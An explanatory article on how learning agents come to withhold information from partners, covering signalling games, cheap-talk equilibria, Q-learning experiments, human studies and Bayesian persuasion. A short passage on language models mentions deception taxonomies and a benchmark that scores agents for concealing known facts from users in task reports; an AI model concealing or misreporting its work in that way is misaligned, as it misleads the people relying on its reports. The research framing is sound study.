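# When learning agents learn to withhold information from their partners

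## What counts as withholding information?

A learning agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that learns its behaviour through practice and reward instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers often train several agents together, and the agents rarely all see the same things, so one may have information that would change what another does. If the agents can send messages, training may lead the informed agent to share all of that information, part of it, or none. Economists, biologists and philosophers studied this choice in people and animals long before anyone trained artificial agents to make it, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

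The basic model goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives a compact version. A sender observes the state of the world, meaning whichever fact is in question, but can respond only by sending a message. A receiver sees the message but not the state, and then acts. Each then gets a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action.

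In a simple example, two robots forage for food, which lies each morning at one of four equally likely sites (north, east, south or west). One robot, the scout, finds the food and lights a lamp in one of four colours, none of which has a preset meaning. Its partner sees only the lamp and drives to one site. The scout is the sender, its partner is the receiver, the food's location is the state and the lamp's colour is the message.

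### How reward alone produces a code

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the standard urn model of how the meanings arise. The scout has one urn for each site, and every urn starts with one ball of each colour. When the food is in the north, the scout draws a ball from the north urn and shows that colour. The partner has one urn for each colour, filled with balls that name sites. It draws from the urn for the colour it sees and drives to the site named on the ball. If it reaches the food, both robots earn a point, and each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the urn it drew from. The first successes are luck, but each one makes the same choices more likely. If blue happens to work for north, the scout becomes slightly more likely to show blue when the food is in the north, and the partner becomes slightly more likely to go north when it sees blue,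 so the two habits reinforce each other. Which colour ends up standing for which site depends on chance in the early draws.

This is reinforcement learning in its simplest form. Neural networks learn in much the same way, with adjustable weights in place of balls. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a common method in which an update raises the weight of whatever choice preceded a reward. Evolutionary selection reaches similar results because robots whose rules score well leave more copies, which inherit those rules. Researchers use the term "emergent communication" for signalling that develops in any of these ways with no language given in advance.

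The lamp brings no reward by itself, so the sender gets feedback on its messages only through what the receiver does with them, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. If the partner ignores the lamp, every colour is as good as any other to the scout, and if the scout shows colours at random, the partner loses nothing by ignoring them. This outcome, known as babbling, can persist even when both robots would gain from a code. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* cites a proof that, in the simplest game, with two equally likely states, two messages and two actions, urn-type learning arrives at a working code with probability 1. Larger games have no such guarantee. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which many evolving populations got stuck with one signal for several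 meanings.

### How far interests are shared

How rewards are divided determines whether the scout has any reason to light the lamp. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so the scout gains whenever its partner finds the food. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as when the two robots compete for a fixed ration. Most situations lie between these two and are called mixed-motive games. For example, the partner's arrival may crowd the scout at a small patch, but a large patch needs two robots to harvest it.

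Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measure common interest between a sender and a receiver on a scale from 0 to 1. For each state, they count the pairs of actions whose ranking the two disagree on, then convert the average across states into a score. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical in every state and 0 if they are reversed in every state. A game that scores 0 need not be zero-sum, because two players can rank everything in opposite order and still share a second-best outcome that suits both nearly as well as their favourite. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) note in *Maynard Smith revisited* that the incentive to communicate disappears in pure conflict. The central question in the theory of cheap talk, the study of messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked, is how much of that incentive remains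 when interests only partly conflict.

### Withholding and what resembles it

An agent withholds information when it has information a partner could use, has a way to pass it on, and does not pass it on in full. The agent does not have to intend this. "Has information" means only that the agent's observations are enough to determine the information and that its behaviour can depend on it, which is about as much as anyone can establish for a trained network.

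In an example from Shea and colleagues, recast here for three of the sites, the scout benefits from withholding information. When the food is in the north or the east, the partner does best by driving straight to it, which gives the partner 10 and the crowded scout 2. If the partner instead waits at a crossroads for leftovers, it gets 8 and the scout gets 10. When the food is in the south, both want the partner there, and each gets 10. If the scout used different colours for north and east, it would get 2 in either case. So it shows one colour for "north or east" and another for south. On seeing the first colour, the partner can't tell which of the two sites has the food, so it does best to wait at the crossroads. Brian Skyrms, the philosopher who recast Lewis's model in evolutionary terms, counted the original example as deception. Shea and colleagues call it strategic withholding instead,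 and they seem to be right, because the first colour means "north or east", which is true every time the scout shows it, and the partner gets more than it would with no lamp at all.

Withholding information differs from lying on the usual definition of a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out that definition, which requires a statement. An omission is therefore not a lie, although a person can deceive by staying silent. Some writers do count withholding with intent to deceive as lying. Silence can also be a statement if the parties have agreed on what it means. In a 1987 California case, a court took a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. This issue arises constantly with trained agents, because training determines what their signals, including silence, mean. If a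 dark lamp has come to mean "no food today", a scout that keeps its lamp dark beside a patch full of food is sending a false message.

Work on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, classifies withholding a little differently. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in such models, lists omission as one mechanism, alongside fabrication and misleading framing, whereas the philosopher Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, treats withholding information as distinct from both lying and deception. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents report honestly on tasks they have done for a user, uses the label "concealment" when an agent knew something important before it wrote its report and left it out, even though the report was presented as complete or should have mentioned it. Concealment in this sense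 is narrower than withholding, which doesn't require a duty to speak.

It is harder to tell whether a vague message withholds information. Pooling means sending the same message in several different situations, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart, as the scout did at the crossroads. The term describes the pattern of messages but not its cause. If the lamp has only two colours, the scout has to pool four sites whatever its rewards, and it withholds nothing because it has no way to tell more. Or the pair may have drifted early in training into using blue for both north and east, a habit that neither robot can improve on by changing alone. A log of the messages could look identical in all of these cases. Telling them apart requires checking the rewards and how many messages the channel allows.

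An agent that never learned to signal can't pass information on, even if it has a message channel, because its messages mean nothing to anyone. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of neural-network agents on simple games with a free message channel. When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate in any game the researchers tried. One of these was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to end up at the same venue but prefer different ones, so an announcement would have been useful. When the players' interests partly agreed, each agent settled on one action, apparently because adapting to a partner that always faces the same game was easier than inventing a code.

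Finally, an agent may know a fact when nothing in its training has connected that fact with its partner's success. The scout registers where the food is but has never been in a situation where it mattered whether its partner found the food. To avoid mistaking ignorance for concealment, Zhang and colleagues count the result of code that an agent runs in one turn as known only from the next turn onwards.

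Sometimes, too, the fact does not matter. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez observe that if one action is best for the receiver in every state, it can ignore all messages and lose nothing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trained agents on a game from biology in which one animal may be thirsty and a related animal holds the water. For most of the payoffs they studied, the best outcome was for the first animal never to signal and for the second to hand over the water anyway, and most of the trained agents learned to do this. It would be odd to call this silence withholding. However, the experiment is a weak test of the point, because within any one setting the animal was either always thirsty or never thirsty and had little to report.

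### Measuring how much a message tells

Mutual information puts a number on what the scout's lamp gives away. Write P(s) for the probability of state s before any message, P(s|m) for its probability once message m has arrived, and P(s, m) for the probability that the two occur together. Then

I(S; M) = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [ P(s|m) / P(s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and messages. The logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. One bit is what it takes to settle a question with two equally likely answers, so the four sites take two.

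| Food is at | Full report | Pooling in pairs | Babbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | blue | blue | random colour |
| East | red | blue | random colour |
| South | green | green | random colour |
| West | yellow | green | random colour |
| Mutual information | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Partner finds the food | 100% | 50% | 25% |

With a full report, blue raises the probability of north from 1/4 to 1. That is a ratio of 4, whose base-2 logarithm is 2, so blue carries two bits, as does every other colour. When each colour stands for a pair of directions, blue raises the probabilities of north and east from 1/4 to 1/2 each. That is a ratio of 2, so blue carries one bit. A random colour leaves every probability unchanged, so the ratio is 1 and the colour carries zero bits.

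The number of bits is a poor guide to how useful the information is. If the scout shows blue for north and green for everything else, the lamp carries about 0.81 bits, less than pooling in pairs, yet the partner still finds the food half the time, because it is always right when the lamp is blue and right on one guess in three otherwise. The number of bits also doesn't show whether the signal is truthful. If a partner has learned to read blue as north and green as south, and the scout then swaps the two colours every time, the lamp still carries the full 2 bits but sends the partner the wrong way on half of all mornings. The shortfall from 2 bits is at most an upper limit on what the scout withholds, because a two-colour lamp or a botched training run also produces one.

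### Signalling is not listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do, from positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does. Their main experiment shows that positive signalling can appear even without positive listening.

The researchers then drew new payoffs every round, showed them to both agents, and let the agents exchange messages before acting. The messages came to predict the sender's own next action. In games with two actions each, the mutual information between message and action was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. To test whether the agents were announcing their plans, as this strongly suggested, the researchers trained them again with a scrambled channel. It replaced every message with a random symbol, so no message could affect the other agent,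 yet the mutual information was still 0.20.

This happened because each agent chose its action and its message with the same inner layers of a neural network. To pick good actions, those layers had to sort situations by the action they called for, and any output attached to them, including the message, reflected that sorting. Even an untrained message output scored 0.17. With separate networks for acting and messaging, the score fell to 0.03.

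Correlation between the message and the *receiver's* action is also an unreliable test, because it can miss cases where the receiver does use the message. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the best reply to a given announcement changes with them, so over many rounds the announcement and the reply look unrelated. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measure the mutual information between the state and the receiver's action. This is sound in their model because the receiver learns about the state only from the message, but that assumption fails for a robot that can smell the food.

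Lowe and colleagues recommend swapping the message while holding the situation fixed, then checking whether the receiver's choice changes. Swapping the message made almost no difference in 89 percent of their two-action games and 99.9 percent of their eight-action games. They warn against the easier test of switching the channel off after training, because a neural network may perform worse when given an unfamiliar input even if the messages never carried any information.

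Establishing withholding requires interventions on both robots. If moving the food changes how the scout drives, the scout has the information. If the partner drives to the matching site when the lamp is set by hand, the scout had a way to pass the information on. A scout that meets both conditions but whose lamp does not track the food is withholding. A pair that trained as rivals from the start is harder to classify if the partner never learned to read the lamp. The question then is why no code formed, rather than why the scout did not use it, and the natural check is to retrain the same pair with a shared reward and see whether a code appears.

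## How much does an agent reveal when talk is free and interests differ?

Whether a code forms, and how precise it becomes, depends on how far apart the robots' interests are. Four separate sites can't represent a slight disagreement about where the partner should go, so suppose instead that the food lies somewhere along a straight track one kilometre long, with every point equally likely. The scout knows the spot and sends a message, and the partner drives along the track and stops. The partner earns the most reward by stopping exactly at the food, but the scout earns the most if the partner stops 50 metres beyond it, which leaves the scout some space.

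Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed games of this kind, and what economists call the Crawford–Sobel model is still the standard account of cheap talk. Write θ for the position of the food, as a fraction of the track from 0 to 1, and *a* for the point where the partner stops. Each robot loses the square of the distance between *a* and its own favourite stopping point:

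partner's loss = (a − θ)²

scout's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The bias b, which is 0.05 here, is the gap between the action the sender wants and the action the receiver wants, given the same facts. Squaring makes one big miss worse than several small ones. It also means that a partner unsure where the food is does best to stop at the average of the possible positions.

Solving the model means finding its equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for each robot, such that neither robot can do better by changing only its own habit.

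### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the scout reported the food's exact position and the partner believed it. When the food is at 400 metres, the scout would like the partner to stop at 450, so it would gain by reporting 450 instead. It has the same reason to add 50 metres almost anywhere on the track. If the partner learns to subtract 50 metres from every report, the scout gains by adding 100, and the exaggeration keeps growing. But no report can exceed one kilometre, so more and more positions at the far end of the track produce the same report.

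Using colours instead of numbers doesn't help, because in any code that gives each position its own message, the scout can send the message for the position 50 metres further on. So no fully honest code is an equilibrium, however small the bias.

That last point depends on positions having no gaps between them. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a case with four positions (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a bias of 3/16. If the food is at 0, an honest scout loses (3/16)², while a scout that claims 1/4 loses only (1/16)². With a bias below 1/8, half the distance between neighbouring positions, even the smallest lie would move the partner too far, so the scout would stay honest. This matters for the experiments below because the learners in them all have a finite number of positions.

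### Why the scout reports only an interval

In any code, each message leads the partner to a stopping point, and the scout picks the message whose stopping point is nearest to θ + b. The scout is indifferent between two neighbouring stopping points when the food is at the position where θ + b is halfway between them. It prefers the lower stopping point if the food is nearer the start than this position, and the higher one if the food is further along. The positions that lead to the same stopping point therefore form an unbroken interval, and the partner learns only which interval the food is in.

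The number of intervals is limited because neighbouring stopping points must be at least 2b apart. In the example, that is 100 metres, which leaves room for at most eleven intervals. To see why, let t be the boundary between two intervals. When the partner hears the message for the lower interval, it knows the food is not beyond t, so it stops at t or before. That is at least b short of t + b, the scout's favourite point when the food is at t. Since t + b is halfway between the two stopping points, the upper one must be at least b beyond it.

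The true limit is much lower, because each interval has to be longer than the one before. Let tₙ₋₁, tₙ and tₙ₊₁ be three successive boundaries. The partner stops in the middle of whichever interval it hears about, so the scout is indifferent at tₙ if

tₙ + b = ½ · [ (tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than its predecessor. If the first has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1 because they fill the track. The first interval needs a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if

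2N(N−1)b < 1.

The long intervals are at the end the scout wants to push its partner towards. The scout would like its partner to believe "far along" anyway, so that message can carry only a vague meaning.

For b = 0.05, the finest code has three intervals, because 2 · 3 · 2 · 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1 and 2 · 4 · 3 · 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the next two are longer than the first by 0.2 and 0.4. The cutoffs are therefore 2/15 and 7/15, or about 133 and 467 metres. The partner stops at 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15.

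We can check the first cutoff by putting the food exactly at 2/15. The scout's favourite stopping point is then 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60. The lower message brings the partner to 4/60 and the upper one to 18/60, both 7/60 from that point. At the second cutoff, the favourite point is 31/60, and the two stops, 18/60 and 44/60, are both 13/60 away.

The same formulas give the finest code for other biases. The last column compares the partner's average loss with its average loss when it gets no information.

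| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cutoffs | Partner's loss, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | none | 100% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 8% |

When the bias is 0.25 or more, not even two intervals are possible, so the scout reveals nothing. At a bias of 0.25, the scout's favourite point is only a quarter of the track from its partner's, so the two still agree about a good deal, but they can't use cheap talk to benefit from that agreement.

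Withholding hurts the scout too. With squared losses, its average loss is always the partner's average loss plus b². Under the three-interval code, the scout's average loss is about 0.0184. If the scout were always honest and its partner always believed it, the scout would lose only 0.0025. Once the scout knows where the food is on a given morning, it gains by withholding, but it loses far more on average because its partner expects it to withhold. The scout would do better if it could commit in advance to a rule for its messages, but cheap talk gives it no way to do that.

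### Why babbling remains possible

On the track, babbling means that the partner ignores every message and stops in the middle. This is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero. With b = 0.05, the game also has an equilibrium with two intervals (divided at 0.4) and one with three.

Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further conditions that this example meets, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. That gives some reason to hope for the finest code, but it doesn't explain how two players would reach it. Wolitzky describes a later argument in which Chen, Kartik and Sobel check whether a sender in the lowest state would gain by proving it. Suppose the food is at the very start of the track and the robots are babbling. The partner drives to 0.5, but the scout wants it to stop at 0.05. If the scout could prove where the food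 is, the partner would stop at 0, which is much closer to 0.05. It seems odd that the partner wouldn't believe the scout here, since the scout normally gains by making the food seem farther along the track. The two-interval code has the same flaw, because it sends the partner to 0.2. Under the three-interval code the partner stops at 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so the scout wouldn't gain by revealing the truth.

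The limit on intervals is specific to this game, and an agent with a strong bias about one question may have none about another. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so it would praise anything, and the buyer would learn nothing from its praise for a single good. But the seller can credibly report which good is better, because it doesn't mind which one sells. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off.

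An unreliable channel can also let a sender reveal more. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of cheap talk experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a game with two kinds of sender. One wants the receiver to recognise it, and the other would rather copy the first than be recognised. When the sender talks directly to the receiver, the receiver learns nothing. But if the only possible message is a pigeon that gets lost half the time, the first kind sends it and the second doesn't. A pigeon that arrives identifies the first kind. If none arrives, the receiver can't be sure which kind it faces and responds cautiously, which is what the second kind wants.

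Few games have a formula as simple as 2N(N−1)b < 1. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied games with any finite number of states and actions and any rewards. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. There are efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium if the receiver has only two actions or the number of states is fixed. But the model doesn't describe how agents reach an equilibrium, even when the equilibria are known.

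### Two learners in the same game

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two independent learning programs play the Crawford–Sobel game. They used six evenly spaced positions from 0 to 1 and gave the receiver eleven stopping points. They ran 1,000 separate training runs at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

Both programs used Q-learning, a close relative of the urn model. The sender keeps a table with a running estimate of the reward for each combination of position and message. After each round, it moves the estimate it just used part of the way towards the reward it received. The receiver does the same for each combination of message and stopping point. Each program tends to choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, which is called exploration. Each program's only record of earlier rounds is its table, so neither can punish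 the other for a lie.

The pairs nearly always ended up playing an equilibrium, usually an interval one. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew. How well these results fit the model depends on the range of bias.

With positions 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, half the gap between neighbours. But the learners used the fully honest code only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already switched to the best code available just above 0.1, which reveals only whether the position is the first, one of the next two, or one of the last three. Between 0.05 and 0.1, the pairs shared less than their incentives allowed. Both agents would have gained from a finer code, so this part of the loss is a coordination failure.

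At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs settled on either the best equilibrium or the second best. The informative code that remains an equilibrium at the highest bias distinguishes only "food at the very start" from "food anywhere else". The partner goes to 0 after the first message and to 0.6 after the second, and a scout with food at 0 prefers to send the partner to 0 as long as its bias is below 0.3. Above that, babbling is the only equilibrium.

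This is good evidence that bias causes withholding, because only the rewards changed while the programs, the number of messages and the training stayed the same. With a bias near zero, the pairs developed a full code, so they could evidently have done so at 0.2 if the rewards had favoured it. The pattern also held when Condorelli and Furlan changed details of the setup. With nine messages for six positions, the sender learned to avoid the spare messages, and with three messages the pairs tended towards the most informative code that three messages allow. More exploration during training brought the pairs closer to the best equilibrium.

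In one variation, where positions near the start were more likely than positions near the end, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored every message, and the sender did better than under babbling. This should not happen in equilibrium, since a receiver can always ignore messages. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good replies to the same message.

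### A learning scout and a partner that keeps up

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns. The motivating case is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose software suggests prices to hosts. The hosts adapt to the software's habits, but no single host is important enough to influence what it learns. In the model, the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and gives the best reply to them, but it can't tell whether a particular message was one of the sender's random trials.

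When the scout and its partner want the same thing, babbling is unstable under these conditions. Suppose that by chance the scout shows blue slightly more often when the food is at 0.1. The partner then stops slightly nearer to 0.1 when it sees blue. This raises the reward for showing blue when the food is near 0.1 and lowers it when the food is at the far end. The scout therefore shows blue more often near 0.1 and less often at the far end, which shifts the partner's response further.

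Calvano and colleagues worked out which codes this process can settle on once random trials are rare. In these codes, positions that share a message are next to each other, the middle position has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one position.

These properties limit how bad the outcome can be. With 21 positions, for example, the middle one stands alone and ten remain on each side. In the worst arrangement, the ten on each side form groups of one, two, three and four, from the middle outwards. Calvano and colleagues score a code by the share of the babbling loss it removes, so babbling scores 0 and full honesty scores 1. The worst arrangement scores 0.98, which is the source of the 98 percent figure. With more positions, the guaranteed score rises towards 1.

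The score overstates how much the scout reveals. Reporting all 21 positions honestly takes 4.39 bits, and the scout's code in the worst arrangement carries 2.99, or about 68 percent. That code still removes 98 percent of the loss because small misses add little to a squared loss, and no group is wider than four neighbouring positions. In a task where a near miss is as bad as a complete one, the same code would score much worse.

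In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995. In another 1,000 runs that started from full honesty, they ranged from 0.985 to 0.997. None of the runs that started from full honesty kept the fully honest code, although no other code would have been better for either side.

The cause was exploration. Suppose the scout is honest four times out of five and otherwise shows a random message. When the partner gets the message for 0.1, there is a one-in-five chance that it is random, so the partner's best reply is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, which is too far towards the middle. If the scout at 0.1 shows the message for position 0 instead, the partner replies with 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is exactly right. So the scout learns to exaggerate, even though both robots want the same thing. Soon several positions near the end of the track share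 a message, and the partner can no longer tell them apart.

By the end of the simulations, only one message in a thousand was an extra random trial, too few to cause this. But the scout explored heavily at the start, and it could get stuck with the groups it formed then because they were still an equilibrium later. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the exploration very slowly, the scout nearly always became fully honest.

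Pooling left over from exploration benefits no one, though someone reading the messages could easily think it was deliberate. The sizes of the groups can help to distinguish it from pooling caused by a bias. When the scout is biased, the intervals get longer towards the end it wants to push its partner towards, whereas the groups left by exploration get larger towards both ends.

### Why a bias keeps the code moving

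With a bias, the same scout never settles down. Calvano and colleagues proved that once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring positions (0.025 for 21 positions), learning cannot settle on any Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. An interval code needs only a few of the 21 available messages. The scout sends the rest only as random trials, so they carry no information, and its partner responds to them by driving to the middle. When the food is at about 0.5 − b, the scout wants its partner to go to the middle, so it starts using one of these idle messages, and the code breaks. The scout could use up the spare messages by treating several as interchangeable, but that isn't stable either, because small chance differences in how often it uses them grow.

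In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the scout lumped the positions at the far end of the track into one or more stable groups. For positions below a cutoff, its messages were almost fully honest at any given moment but kept changing, in a rotation that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. For each position, the scout learned to use the message of a position further along. The message for the lowest position gradually fell out of use, until the partner read it as "no news" and drove to the middle. The scout then started using it again for a position near the middle, and the rotation continued.

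Both sides did better on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The scout could always gain by changing its messages, which can't happen in an equilibrium. But it learns slowly, and the partner adjusts its interpretation at every step, so the scout's exaggeration never gets far ahead. The conflict of interest is as large as before, but the scout doesn't fully exploit it.

Reducing exploration more slowly restored honesty when interests matched, but eventually made the scout's own results worse when they differed. A designer who doesn't know whether the software's goals match its users' goals therefore can't pick a schedule that is best in both cases.

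### What the two sets of results support

When the bias is zero, the two papers' results nearly agree, and the learners develop a highly informative code. When there is a bias, Condorelli and Furlan's pairs settle into an equilibrium, while Calvano and colleagues' scout keeps changing its code and reveals more than it would in any equilibrium.

The most likely reason is that the two models treat unused messages differently. In Condorelli and Furlan's model, the sender and receiver both learn by trial and error and explore less over time. Once the sender has dropped a message, the receiver gets almost no new experience of it and keeps whatever reply it last learned. If that reply doesn't tempt the sender to use the message again, the code lasts. In the other model, the random trials never stop completely and the receiver always draws the right conclusion from them, so an unused message always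 comes to mean "somewhere on the track" and always tempts a scout near the middle. Neither paper tests its sender with the other's kind of receiver, so this explanation is an inference. The papers also differ in the number of positions, but that seems less likely to matter, because Condorelli and Furlan reached the same main conclusions with three, six and nine positions.

Calvano and colleagues extended their proofs to a receiver that has to learn, but only if it comes to learn much faster than the sender. They suspect, but have not tested, that a slower receiver would get less information and that communication might even collapse into babbling.

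Condorelli and Furlan's results are the better guide for two agents that train together and then stop learning. They suggest that the Crawford–Sobel equilibria predict fairly well how much the sender will reveal, with some extra loss when the bias is small. Calvano and colleagues' results fit an adviser that goes on learning while its audience keeps up. A high score today then doesn't mean the messages will keep their meaning, and an observer using last month's code would misread many of them. The agents in both papers are lookup tables with a single number to report, so the results isolate the incentive well but give little evidence of how a neural network with the same bias would behave.

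### How people play the game

People tend to be more honest than the equilibria allow. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory mainly on undergraduates in Los Angeles. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and could report any of these numbers or have the computer pick one from a set. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most if the choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, the bias. No two people played together more than once.

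The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between the true number and the message means perfectly honest reports, and 0 means babbling.

| Bias | True number and message: predicted | Observed | True number and receiver's choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
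| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the bias grew, less information got through, as the model predicts. At every bias above 0.5, however, the messages revealed more than they would in equilibrium. The published version, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006), takes its title from this finding. But at biases of 1.2 and 2, the receivers' choices tracked the truth slightly less well than predicted, so whether people communicated too much or too little depends on whether one measures the senders' messages or the receivers' choices.

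Cai and Wang attribute the gap to mismatched expectations. Some senders told the truth, while others exaggerated by the amount of the bias. Some receivers believed the reports they got, and others subtracted the bias. At a bias of 4, a receiver who subtracted it from an honest report of 7 chose 3. Receivers at that bias earned about 66 points on average, less than the 72 or so they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29.

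Blume and colleagues describe over-communication as a persistent theme of the research, and Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, reach a similar view of the past 25 years of work. Experiments support the prediction that less information is revealed when the bias is larger, but they give little or no support to the specific equilibria predicted.

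People may differ from the learning programs partly because they get less practice. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning in a session of 31 rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations for at least ten million. But practice can't explain everything, because in one experiment that Blume and colleagues review, communication beyond what any equilibrium allows remained strong in the last five of 40 rounds. People also start with a shared language in which "seven" already means seven, and many of them begin by telling the truth or believing what they are told. A Q-learning table starts with neither a shared language nor these habits, so any truthful communication has to come from the rewards.

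## What changes when the sender can commit to a rule or prove what it says?

The scout on the track would lose less on average if, before setting out, it could bind itself to a rule for choosing messages and show that rule to its partner. Its average loss exceeds its partner's by b² under any rule, so at any bias it would choose the rule that is best for its partner, which is to report every position exactly. At b = 0.3, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the scout's average loss would fall from about 0.173 to 0.09.

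In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. Commitment doesn't always lead to honesty. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* with an example in which the sender commits to a rule that hides most of what it could reveal.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A judge has to convict or acquit a defendant and wants the verdict to be correct. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent (the model assumes that the judge convicts at exactly 50 percent).

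The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and must by law report the full result. The model represents an investigation as two probabilities, the probability that it ends in an accusation if the defendant is guilty and the probability that it does if the defendant is innocent.

A perfect investigation accuses only the guilty, so the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always accuses the guilty and also accuses an innocent defendant with probability q. After an accusation, the probability of guilt is

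0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q),

which is at least 0.5 as long as q is no more than 3/7. With q = 3/7, the investigation ends in an accusation 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of the time, and the judge convicts every time. The judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but convicting after an accusation is still a reasonable choice.

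This result depends on commitment. A prosecutor who could say anything would accuse a defendant even after learning that the defendant was innocent. If any message led to a conviction, the prosecutor would send it in every case. The judge would then still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit, so the conviction rate without commitment is zero.

| | Innocent defendants accused | Probability of guilt after an accusation | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts | Mutual information |
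|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | none | 1 | 30% | 100% | 0.88 bits |
| Best rule for the prosecutor | 3 in 7 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0.28 bits |
| No commitment | all | 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |

The judge gains nothing from the 0.28 bits, because acquitting everyone would also produce the correct verdict 70 percent of the time. The prosecutor adds false accusations until the judge is only just willing to convict, which removes all the value the accusations had for the judge.

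A stricter judge gets more information. If the judge convicted only at a probability of 0.9 or more, the prosecutor could accuse only one in 21 innocent defendants, the conviction rate would fall to a third, and the investigation would carry 0.72 bits of information. The lenient judge's preferences are closer to the prosecutor's, yet that judge learns less. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this can happen in their model, unlike in earlier work on strategic communication such as the Crawford–Sobel model, where a smaller bias allows a finer code.

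### When partial withholding pays

However the prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge's beliefs must average to the starting probability of guilt, 0.3. Under the prosecutor's best rule, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0 in 40 percent of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60 percent, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A rule that raises the judge's belief in some cases must therefore lower it in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this averaging requirement is the only constraint on a sender facing a rational receiver, so if a set of beliefs averages to the starting probability, some rule produces it.

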